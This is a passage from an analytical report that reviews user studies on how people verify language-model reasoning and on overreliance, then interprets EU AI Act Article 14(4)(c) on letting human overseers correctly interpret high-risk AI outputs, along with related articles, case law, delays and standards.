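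Rahman and colleagues' participants spent an average of 11 minutes on each claim. At that rate, an overseer with 60 cases a day would need 11 hours. Some of that time may be avoidable, because Khan and colleagues' judges did no better when they could question the debaters than when they only read the transcript.

### Steps that people can check one at a time

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting the same reasoning. The study gave 125 people ten solutions each to grade-school word problems and asked whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. One group saw an ordinary reasoning chain. The other three saw the problem and a summary of its key figures on the left and the solution on the right, shown to one group as highlighted text, to another as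 simple code and to the third as a diagram. In these three versions, each quantity had the same colour wherever it appeared, and buttons let people move through the steps.

| Format | Errors detected | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | about 60 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | about 60 seconds |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

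People found more errors in slightly less time. They also preferred the diagram, so their ratings agreed with their performance here. The interactive versions differed from the ordinary chain in several ways, so the summary or the colours may have contributed as much to the improvement as dividing up the steps.

An error-detection rate doesn't count false alarms. The researchers drew the solutions from a pool of 450 with a planted error and only 50 without, so someone who called every solution wrong would detect all the errors and, with that mix, be right nine times out of ten. Participants also had to name the faulty step, which makes this strategy less useful, but a higher detection rate alone can't show that people got better at telling good solutions from bad.

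In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) used problems from the same collection but gave people equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. He tested a new format in which each step stated its goal, premises and result, so that a reader could check it without remembering the rest. Readers could click on a step to see which earlier steps it depended on. If they found a mistake, they could describe it, and the model would redo the solution from that point. Eighty people judged four solutions each, in either this format or an ordinary chain.

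| | Ordinary chain | Self-contained steps |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1–7) | 5.43 | 5.83 |
| Ease of use (1–7) | 5.69 | 6.09 |
| Trust (1–7) | 6.03 | 6.13 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 68% | 62% |
| Wrong solutions that people's feedback corrected | 60% | 36% |

Users reported that the new format was more useful and easier to use, and these gains were statistically significant. Both measures of performance were lower with the new format, though not significantly. The standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect on correct judgements from a loss of about 17 percentage points to a gain of about 5, so a large benefit is unlikely.

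The last row covers only people who recognised at least one wrong solution. They were 24 of the 43 people with ordinary chains, but 13 of the 37 with self-contained steps. This gap could also be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the new format helped people notice mistakes.

Length probably explains part of the difference between the two experiments. Zhou and colleagues rearranged the same content, and people read it faster. Schröppel's steps repeated context that an ordinary chain leaves implicit, which made the model's output about three times as long. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' theory that people check an explanation when checking takes little effort. Schröppel's errors may also have been harder to see, because they were real failures by a model that solves about 95% of these problems, while Zhou and colleagues planted theirs. Lim and colleagues' comparison of formats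 is another reason not to assume that more structure is better, since plain steps beat most of the more elaborate layouts.

Some decisions have no known correct answer, so researchers need another way to evaluate them. Chang, Srinivasan and Palani (2026), in *Criticality*, built a tool that divides a model's reasoning into editable parts, such as assumptions and consequences, and links each claim to passages that support or contradict it. Thirteen people used both this tool and ChatGPT 5 Pro to make decisions based on long reports. Raters who didn't know which tool each written justification came from preferred those from the new tool. This is better evidence than users' own opinions, but a bad decision can still have a well-argued justification.

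### Marking what to check

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, told people directly which parts of an answer to doubt. Their participants used a search tool built on a language model to choose the car with more cargo space for its length. In a first experiment, the tool tended to give the wrong cargo space for one car. On that task, 47% of its users chose correctly, compared with 93% of people using an ordinary search engine.

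In the second experiment, 120 people used a similar tool. One group saw numbers in red when the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. A second group also saw the other numbers in green, and a third saw plain text. On the task where the tool tended to be wrong, 26% of people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours. Accuracy on the easy tasks was high in all three groups.

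The marks helped by prompting people to search again, and the second search usually gave them the right figure. Among people with marks who began by asking the tool to compare the two cars directly, 5 of 24 ran a useful follow-up search on an easy task, and 15 of 31 did so on the hard one. Among the 19 people with plain text who began the same way, only two ran such a search on either task.

The coloured marks improved performance, but people who saw them rated the tool's reliability and the overall experience slightly, though not significantly, lower than people who saw plain text. Schröppel's format had the opposite result, improving ratings but not performance.

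The researchers set up nearly ideal conditions. They gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first search on the hard task, so the red marks fell mostly on real errors and a second search led to the correct answer. In everyday use, warnings will miss some errors and mark some correct figures. The probability a model assigns to a word is also an imperfect guide to whether a statement is true, and developers may not provide it. Spatharioti and colleagues had to use an older model for the second experiment because the newer one didn't provide these probabilities.

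Highlighting can also make judgement worse. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) had models mark the key facts in a question and use matching colours where those facts reappeared in the answer. With the colours, people checked answers in about 47 seconds instead of 62 and were better at recognising right answers. But they were also more likely to believe wrong answers.

The difference may lie in what the colour marks. In Nguyen and colleagues' design, it shows that a figure came from the question, but a model can copy every figure correctly and then combine them wrongly. A loan officer who sees the applicant's income highlighted in both the file and the reasons learns that the tool read the file properly, which is reassuring, but not whether it applied the right rule. Kim and colleagues' source links could contradict the AI's answer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' highlights only confirmed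 what the model had used.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

The best-known test of making people think first is *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, with 199 participants. It tested three designs, in which people made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, had to wait for the recommendation, or saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary displays of a recommendation and an explanation, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was also larger on average for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the designs may be least useful for overseers who rarely think hard without prompting.

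Experiments with language models often have everyone answer before seeing any advice, so that researchers can see who changes their mind. Without a group that didn't answer first, researchers can't measure how much answering first helps, but the results do show that it offers limited protection against being swayed. In 140 of Rahman and colleagues' sessions, a person who had started with the right answer faced a single adviser arguing for the wrong one, and about half of these people gave up their answer. When the adviser was right and the person had started out wrong, the person switched in about three quarters of sessions. Recchia and colleagues' participants had also answered first, yet the average probability they gave to the chatbot's answer rose from 53% to 81%.

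Deciding first takes more work, because the overseer has to assess every case without help, and organisations often buy the system to save that work. But it has an advantage even if it doesn't change anyone's mind. An organisation that records people's decisions before and after they see the recommendation can find out how often they abandon right answers for wrong recommendations, at least in cases where the truth later becomes known.

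### Better judgement or more caution?

The next table compares how the designs changed acceptance of right and wrong recommendations, in percentage points where possible. The first two results columns show behaviour, and the last shows only what users said.

| Design | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Users' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided instead of one-sided explanation | −14 | −21 | – |
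| Source passages instead of one-sided explanation | −8 | −19 | – |
| Source passages added to one-sided explanation | 0 | −8 | – |
| Red marks on doubtful numbers | Little change | −27 | No significant change |
| Red and green marks | Little change | −32 | No significant change |
| Matching colours for source facts | Up | Up | – |
| Interactive steps instead of an ordinary chain | – | −7 to −12 (errors missed) | Diagram preferred |
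| Self-contained steps instead of an ordinary chain | No significant change in overall accuracy | No significant change in overall accuracy | More useful, easier to use |
| Thinking first (the 2021 experiment) | – | Down | Worst for the most effective designs |

The table omits debate because judges in the debate experiments chose between two answers and had no recommendation to accept or reject. The rows come from different tasks and comparison groups, so the table is more reliable for the direction of each effect than for ranking the designs.

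The more successful designs directed people to something specific and gave them a way to check it. Khan and colleagues' judges had quotations that software had verified, and Spatharioti and colleagues' participants had a doubtful number and a search box. Zhou and colleagues put the original problem beside each step. This pattern fits the theories of Fok and Weld and of Vasconcelos and colleagues. The Wikipedia passages let people verify the answer but took much longer to read. Self-contained steps were easy to check in principle but gave people far more to read.

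None of these features deals directly with omissions. Red marks can only flag text that is displayed, and a loan officer can verify every quotation without learning that the applicant has another debt. A good argument against the recommendation could mention that debt. Revealing such omissions may be the best reason to show both sides, but these experiments did not test this benefit separately.

Several of these designs may only make people reject more recommendations. This is largely true of two-sided explanations. In Si and colleagues' experiment, overreliance fell, but underreliance rose enough to leave d′ unchanged. Telling people to be more careful might have had the same effect. For interactive steps, we can't tell from the detection rates without also knowing the false-alarm rates.

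The objection is weakest for the coloured marks, because people with marks still chose well on the easy tasks. They responded to a warning by searching again rather than simply rejecting the answer. If a second look is quick and reliable, a mistaken warning takes a little time but need not lead to a wrong decision. But an overseer who cannot look again, as with a prediction of who will repay a loan, can only accept or reject the recommendation. The warning would then help only if marked recommendations were wrong more often than the rest.

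## What does Article 14(4)(c) require?

Developers can choose among these displays, but EU law will limit the choice for some uses. Article 14(4)(c) of the AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to enable overseers "to correctly interpret" the output. The Act doesn't define "interpret", so whether companies must show reasons depends on the surrounding words, the neighbouring articles and the purpose of human oversight.

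### The provision phrase by phrase

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Interpreting the system's output correctly is one of five abilities that overseers must have. They must also be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override the output, and stop the system.

The people who must have these abilities are the "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned". A loan officer is one of them if the bank has given the officer that role, but a loan applicant is not. If the bank instead assigns oversight to a supervisor who reviews one decision in fifty, point (c) literally covers the supervisor and not the officers who read every recommendation.

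The duty to enable them falls mainly on the *provider*, because the paragraph covers how the system "shall be provided to the deployer". According to the definitions on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page, a provider develops a system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A bank that builds its own credit tool is both. Article 14(3) lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, the provider of the loan tool could define the 18% on the screen or tell banks to train their officers to read it.

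"Enabled" refers to what overseers are able to do, so a provider does not break the rule just because a distracted officer misreads a clear screen. It is less obvious whether a provider enables people by giving them something they could use but rarely do, like the written directions in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments. Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", which is a reason to look at what overseers actually do in ordinary working conditions.

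The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to all five abilities. Under Article 14(3), oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A tool for €500 overdrafts may therefore need simpler support than one for mortgages. But the phrase probably does not permit leaving overseers to misread the output, because Article 14(1) requires effective oversight without that qualification.

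### What it means to interpret correctly

Interpreting the loan officer's 18% could mean understanding it, judging whether declining is right, or knowing how it came about. The provision must cover understanding, because an officer who mistakes a probability for a ranking has not interpreted it correctly. One could argue that it covers only understanding, because the Act deals with overriding an output separately, in point (d), and Article 13 distinguishes between interpreting an output and using it appropriately.

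However, understanding an estimate includes knowing how far to trust it. Suppose the provider tested the tool mostly on salaried employees, and the applicant is self-employed. An officer who knows that 18% is the probability of default within a year, but not that the figure is unreliable for this applicant, does not fully understand the output. The purpose of oversight under Article 14(2) is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and an officer who does not know when to doubt the figure can do little to achieve that.

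The provision can't require overseers to be right about every recommendation. Nobody knows in advance whether a particular borrower will repay, and Article 13 requires providers to state a system's expected accuracy, which implies that some outputs will be wrong. Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. With some exceptions, a deployer can't act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The legislators could have required overseers to verify the outputs of other high-risk systems too, but they wrote "interpret" instead.

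The wording gives least support to a general duty to show how the system produced its output, because it refers to the output and not to the process behind it. The process can still matter. In the payroll example, the recruiter took the score as a measure of suitability, although the applicant's graduation year had lowered it. This misinterpretation affects a fundamental right, and the displayed reasons did nothing to prevent it.

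### The tools and methods "available"

Point (c) ends with "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". The text doesn't make clear whether "available" refers to the tools supplied with the system or to methods known in the field. Under the first reading, a provider that supplies no tools has nothing to take into account, while under the second, a provider would need a good reason to ignore a proven method.

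*Requirements on Interpretation Tools for AI Systems* (2025) defines an interpretation tool as anything that gives information about a system beyond its output and technical documentation. Its examples include methods for estimating uncertainty as well as methods for generating explanations, so a tool need not provide an explanation to qualify. A range of 12% to 26% around the estimated default probability would count, as would a reasoning chain.

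### How the wording changed after 2021

The European Commission's original proposal used different wording. *Translational model for Human Oversight measures*, a plan for overseeing an AI system for students in Helsinki, quotes the proposal at length.

| | 2021 proposal | Act in force |
|---|---|---|
| What must enable overseers | The oversight measures | The way the provider supplies the system |
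| Qualification | "as appropriate to the circumstances" | "as appropriate and proportionate" |
| Point (a), capacities and limitations | "fully understand" | "properly understand the relevant" ones |
| Point (c), what to take into account | "in particular" the system's characteristics and the available interpretation tools and methods | "for example" the available interpretation tools and methods |

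The changes came in stages. Algolia's *Article 14* page reproduces a draft that already had "properly understand" but still had "appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances".

Under the proposal, anyone deciding what correct interpretation required had to consider "in particular" the system's characteristics and the available tools. The Act mentions only the tools, and only as an example, which weakens the argument that a provider must supply an explanation tool. The change in wording is probably not just stylistic, because point (b) still uses "in particular" to single out systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions.

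Removing "the characteristics of the system" is harder to interpret. The legislators may have wanted to spare overseers from learning how a model works. Or they may have thought the words unnecessary, since point (a) already covers the system's capacities and limitations. If the second explanation is right, the removal left the duty much as it was.

Several of the changes, such as replacing "fully" with "properly", make the paragraph less demanding. But the new opening words more clearly make the provider responsible for supplying a system that people can interpret. The history therefore suggests that the legislators wanted flexibility about the means, but it doesn't show that they stopped caring whether overseers interpret the output correctly.

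### What Article 13 adds

Article 13 is about the information that providers give deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system's operation must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This duty has no "where applicable" attached. The system also needs instructions for use, and four of the items that they must contain bear on interpretation:

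| Item in Article 13(3) | What the instructions must cover | When |
|---|---|---|
| (b)(ii) | Expected accuracy, and known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it | Always |
| (b)(iv) | The system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output | "Where applicable" |
| (b)(vii) | Information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately | "Where applicable" |
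| (d) | Oversight measures, including technical measures that make outputs easier to interpret | Always |

The Act treats explaining and interpreting as different things, since it lists them in separate items. The condition on item (b)(iv) also implies that some high-risk systems may lawfully have no ability to explain their outputs, because the condition would be pointless if every system needed that ability.

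Item (d) supports the opposite reading, because it seems to imply that providers will have put some technical measures in place. But those measures could be a clearly labelled score or a warning about unusual applicants. A provider could also describe only the measures that exist.

The instructions must always include the expected accuracy. An overseer may find this more useful than reasons, as in the invented example at the start. Providers must also describe performance for specific groups "when appropriate", and from this the loan officer would learn about the weaker results for self-employed applicants.

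### Automation bias and the choice of overseers

Point (b) of Article 14(4) requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Explanations can make people accept more wrong answers, as they did in Kim and colleagues' experiment, so point (c) would conflict with point (b) if it were read as requiring as much explanation as possible.

But point (b) only requires awareness, so a provider could comply with its literal wording by displaying a warning, even if the warning changed nobody's decisions. Article 14(1), which requires effective oversight, and point (c), which concerns correct interpretation, together protect more strongly against overreliance.

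According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must use the system in line with its instructions and choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They may still organise their own staff and resources. Necessary support could reasonably include enough time to read any explanations.

Oversight can therefore fail even if one side does its work well. A provider may define its score precisely, but the bank may assign oversight to someone who has never assessed a loan. Training the bank's staff won't help if the provider hasn't established what the score measures.

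The 2026 amendment to the Act relaxed Article 4, which sets a more general duty about staff knowledge. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26 has no such disclaimer for overseers, who must still have the competence their role requires.

### The overseer and the person affected

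Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation of certain decisions, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right excludes critical infrastructure systems (point 2 of Annex III) and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

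The main such law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions based solely on automated processing. The leading judgment on what this means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received even suggested that she was creditworthy. An expert appointed by that court thought she should get the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a year's worth of comparable scores.

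The Court of Justice held that the customer had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, mainly so that she could express her point of view and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough to satisfy this right. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company believed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the authority or court, which would weigh the interests on both sides. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court adds that the person must be able to understand which data the company used and how.

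The judgment interprets the GDPR and not the AI Act, but it helps to show how the two kinds of reader differ.

| | Overseer, AI Act Article 14(4)(c) | Affected person, AI Act Article 86 | Affected person, GDPR Article 15(1)(h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | Mainly the provider | Deployer | Organisation responsible for the data processing |
| What the person gets | The ability to interpret outputs correctly | An explanation of the AI's role and the decision's main elements | An explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied |
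| When it matters | While the system is in use | After a decision | After a solely automated decision |
| Main purpose | Preventing or reducing risks | A remedy for the individual | Expressing a view and contesting the decision |

Suppose the bank tells a rejected applicant, "If your monthly income had been €300 higher, the tool would have recommended approval." The applicant learns that income mattered and can object if the bank recorded it incorrectly. The loan officer learns less, because the statement doesn't show whether 18% is a good estimate. The officer would benefit from knowing that the tool is less accurate for self-employed people, but that fact alone wouldn't explain any applicant's rejection.

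Faithfulness also matters more to the applicant's right than to Article 14(4)(c). An explanation of the principles "actually applied" can't be a plausible story that a model wrote afterwards. A raw trace many pages long would probably fail too, because it is neither concise nor easy to understand. Article 14(4)(c) doesn't contain the words "actually applied", so an overseer might interpret an output correctly using only accuracy figures and source documents.

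The two needs overlap when the deployer has to answer an applicant. A recruiter who misunderstands why the tool gave a low score will pass that misunderstanding on to the applicant. Yet Article 13 doesn't clearly require the provider to prevent this. It ties the degree of transparency to the duties in Section 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. A deployer should therefore ask for the information it will need before buying the system.

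*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively, much as the Court held for the GDPR. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, the new right will probably have limited practical effect because it is secondary to the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. It could still matter where a person makes the final decision, since the GDPR right covers only solely automated decisions.

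### Must the system be explainable?

In Dun & Bradstreet, the Court repeated that it interprets a provision by considering its wording, its context and the objectives of the rules around it. The same method can test the competing readings of Article 14(4)(c).

The most demanding reading is that the Act in effect requires systems that can explain their outputs. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide, comes close to this reading. It links explainability techniques to Article 13(1) and to the items in Article 13(3) on explaining and interpreting outputs, but it says only that these practices "can help providers" comply, not that the Act requires them. *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* also partly supported this reading in its discussion of the 2021 proposal. It recommended a dashboard that shows which data the system uses and how it constructs an output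 from them, and explanations that people can debate and contest.

The best textual argument for this reading is that Article 13(1) requires the system's *operation* to be transparent, and a labelled score reveals little about how a system operates. But the same sentence limits this transparency to what deployers need to interpret and use the output. Article 14(4)(c) also doesn't mention explanations, though the legislators used that word in Article 86, where they wanted people to receive one.

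A general requirement would also be broader than necessary for its purpose. For example, an imaging tool might give a 70% probability that a lung nodule is malignant. If, in tests, about 70% of nodules with that score were malignant, and the radiologist knows which patients the tests covered, the radiologist can interpret the figure correctly without an explanation of how the tool processed the image.

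### Are instructions and training enough?

At the other extreme, a provider might argue that a good manual and a training course always suffice. Article 14(3) partly supports this, because it lets providers rely on measures that the deployer carries out. Training can also work. *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* suggests teaching staff what outputs to expect for students who are on track or at risk, and what help each output should lead to. For a simple score with a clear definition, little more may be needed.

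Reading Article 14(4)(c) as always satisfied by documents and courses doesn't fit the text, because the design duties would then add nothing. Article 14(1) requires providers to design and develop the system itself for effective oversight, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". Article 13 also makes transparent operation and instructions for use separate requirements.

Suppose half of a bank's loan officers still read "18" as a position in a ranking after training, because the screen doesn't label the number. The provider could fix this by adding a three-word label. It would be odd to say the provider had supplied the system in a way that enables correct interpretation just because the manual defined the number correctly.

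*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that do even less, pointing to an organisational chart and assuming it satisfies Article 26. A chart may show who is responsible for oversight, but not whether that person has the necessary competence or authority.

### A required result with the means left open

Article 14(4)(c) is best read as requiring the provider to make correct interpretation possible but letting the provider choose how. *Requirements on Interpretation Tools for AI Systems* supports this reading, noting that the Act doesn't strictly mandate interpretation tools. It also argues that supplying one is not enough, because the output of many explanation methods has no well-defined meaning and is easy to misread.

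It therefore proposes that a provider who recommends a tool should state what the tool is for, how it can fail, what its output means, how accurate that output is and how to act on it. If a tool gives 95% confidence intervals, for example, the provider should have evidence that about 95% of them contain the true value. These are proposals for future standards, not legal requirements, but they show how a provider could justify its choice of means.

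The text supports this reading. "Correctly" describes a result, "for example" leaves the means open, and Article 14(3) allows measures built into the system, measures taken by the deployer, or both. The provider may still need to supply an explanation if overseers can't interpret the system's output without one.

The choice between readings matters most when an explanation makes people worse at their task. Suppose a provider adds a written rationale to its loan tool, and loan officers then accept more wrong recommendations without getting better at telling them from correct ones. The rationale would count towards compliance if the Act required explainable systems, but if the Act requires correct interpretation, it does not count and may be a reason to find that the provider has not complied.

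One serious objection is that a duty concerning correct interpretation is harder to enforce than a duty to display reasons. Authorities can easily see whether a screen displays reasons, but they need evidence about people to know whether those people interpret an output correctly. Enforcement is still possible, since experiments measure something similar.

The other is that for some systems no known method may work. A strict authority could then conclude that nobody may sell the system for that use, while a more lenient one could decide that "appropriate and proportionate" excuses a provider that has done all it reasonably can. The Act's reference to technical feasibility gives the provider only limited help, because it applies to measures built into the system but not to those the deployer carries out. The wording doesn't settle which reading is right, and courts will have little chance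 to decide until the duty applies.

### When the duty applies

The original Act would have applied the article to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The legislators postponed this through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. It sets two dates for Articles 13, 14 and 26:

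- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring.
- **2 August 2028** for systems that are high-risk because of the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, which include those on medical devices.

The stated reasons for the delay are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The consolidated text marks amended passages and shows none in Article 14, so for overseers the duty applies later but is no weaker. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) objects that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only buy time, leaving in place demands on high-risk systems that she considers excessive.

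If a provider lawfully placed a system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Under the amendment's recitals, this exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore go to new customers in 2029 without complying with Article 14, as long as its design had not changed significantly. A tool built on a language model may lose the exemption sooner, because replacing the underlying model could well count as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

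The rules for products may also change. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and it can limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to systems covered by that law. Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery, but the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is doubtful how much people can use this right before then.

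### Does it cover a general-purpose assistant?

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its *intended purpose*, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, promotional materials, statements and technical documentation. An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude therefore isn't covered merely because someone could ask it for advice about a loan or a job candidate. A person who asks a chatbot at home whether to take out a loan isn't a deployer either, because the use is personal.

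However, a system is not exempt just because it is built on a general-purpose model. A company that uses Claude or GPT to build a product that ranks job applicants is the provider of a hiring system and must enable its customers' overseers to interpret the rankings. The 2026 amendment also lists generative systems based on general-purpose models among the technologies that official assessors of high-risk systems may be qualified to examine.

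The hardest case is a recruiter who pastes forty CVs into an ordinary assistant and asks for the best five. The assistant's developer may never have intended this use, but IAPP advises that classification also depends on how an organisation deploys a system. It contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks applicants. Under Article 25 of the original Act, a company that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. It is uncertain whether one recruiter's request would count as such a change, but a standing instruction to screen every applicant this way would be much stronger evidence of one.

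The recruiter's employer could then be responsible for enabling its own staff to interpret the rankings correctly, even though it didn't build the model and probably can't see the model's raw reasoning trace.

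## Would showing a reasoning chain satisfy the requirement?

A provider of hiring software might add a reasoning chain to every recommendation and tell its customers that this is how it complies with Article 14(4)(c). If the Act requires correct interpretation but does not specify how to achieve it, the chain can contribute to compliance, but the provider also needs evidence that recruiters who see the chain interpret the output correctly.

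### The case for yes

A reasoning chain fits the wording of the provision because it counts as an interpretation tool under a broad definition, and the Act doesn't favour one kind of tool over another. Recruiters can also read a reasoning chain without training in statistics, unlike a list of feature weights.

A non-binding guide to human oversight from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) gives this view some support. For point (c), the agency recommends moving from general information to particular details, adapting the language to the reader, and using counterfactuals (statements of what would have changed the result), all of which a well-written chain could do.

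The guide's example gives less support for showing chains. It describes a system that helps officials grant public aid to families. The officials learn how accurate the predictions are and how consistently the system treats similar families, along with details of individual predictions. The guide includes natural-language reasons mainly for the families, who want to know why they received one amount rather than another.

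Some experiments also support the case for chains. Reasons helped people understand the results of data queries, and people who saw explanations corrected nearly half of an AI's mistakes on law-school admission questions. A chain can also make it easier for overseers to override the output, as point (d) requires them to be able to do. A recruiter who reads "no forklift licence" but has the licence on file knows why the recommendation is wrong, which they couldn't tell from a score of 48 alone.

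### The case for no

Points (b) and (d) are meant to stop overseers from simply deferring to the system. But in Kim and colleagues' study, showing people reasons made them accept more wrong answers to factual questions. In the newer version of Lane and colleagues' paper, reasons made innovation screeners less likely to overrule a mistaken AI.

A warning about automation bias and an override button might satisfy the literal wording of both points. But in the European Commission's text, paragraph 4 begins "For the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3", and paragraph 1 requires effective oversight. The provider makes oversight less effective if it adds a feature that makes recruiters less likely to override wrong recommendations.

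The chain may also be an inaccurate account of what produced the output, and a provider that builds its tool on a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google can't check it against the raw reasoning trace.

These are reasons to doubt a chain, but they don't show that every chain fails. For example, traces did not make people accept more wrong answers on the science problems in Palod and colleagues' study. Neither an authority nor the provider can assume that a particular chain misleads or helps recruiters.

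### Which sense of "interpret"?

Suppose the tool displays "Score: 48 out of 100. Reject." Whether a chain is enough depends on what the recruiter has to get right.

| Sense of "interpret" | Is a chain enough? | More direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding what 48 measures | Only if it defines the score, which a label could do more simply | Recruiters' answers to questions about the score |
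| Judging whether to reject this applicant | Only if tests show that it helps | Recruiters' decisions on right and wrong recommendations, with and without the chain |
| Knowing what produced the 48 | No, because it may omit the deciding factor | Scores for the same CV with one detail changed |

Article 14(4)(c) most clearly covers understanding, so a provider could comply without a reasoning chain if its labels, accuracy figures and training let recruiters understand the score and its limits. A provider that relies on a chain to help recruiters judge recommendations should be able to show that the chain helps.

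The provision is least likely to require full knowledge of how each output came about. In its overview of the Act, the European Commission acknowledges that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so it would be odd to require every overseer to know this. For the same reason, a provider shouldn't present a fluent reasoning chain as the true cause of a score.

### The standards are not ready

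The safest way to prove compliance will be to follow a *harmonised standard*, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if a system meets a standard referenced in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that it complies unless they can prove otherwise. The Commission reviews each standard against the Act before adding the reference.

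The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By 21 October 2026 they had published one of the requested standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's research service. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the standards on transparency (prEN 18229-2) and human oversight (prEN 18229-3) as still in development.

The draft on human oversight was open for public comment in Germany until 7 October 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a listing by DIN, the German standards body. DIN's table of contents for the draft includes clauses called "Testing for automation bias" and "Output interpretation support for designated persons". The drafters evidently consider testing part of oversight, but the testing clause is less than a page long, so it is unlikely to set out a detailed experiment.

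Criticism of that clause may come too late for the first edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary procedure for delayed AI standards. If the public consultation has a positive outcome, the standards bodies can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version.

DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists a draft of international guidance that was open for comment until February 2026. Following the guidance might improve a provider's practice, but only a harmonised standard creates the presumption of compliance.

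### What the Commission's guidelines cover

The draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 explain which AI systems are high-risk, but not how to comply with Article 14. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives the example of a tool that ranks job applications, which remains high-risk even if a manager signs off on the final hire. Arthur Cox, another law firm, also reads the draft as making human oversight a condition of compliance, not a way to avoid high-risk status. A provider therefore can't avoid that status by giving a manager a reasoning chain to read and calling the tool advisory.

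When the draft classification guidelines came out, Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported that the Commission would follow them with guidelines on complying with the obligations. According to Interoperable Europe, a Commission website, the guidance planned for 2026 will cover the high-risk requirements. That guidance could be more useful on reasoning chains than the classification draft.

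### Checklists and experiments

Without a harmonised standard, providers must decide for themselves what evidence to collect. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of options from checklists to experiments. With a checklist, an auditor might confirm that overseers have received training and that the system has a stop button. In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs and override them correctly.

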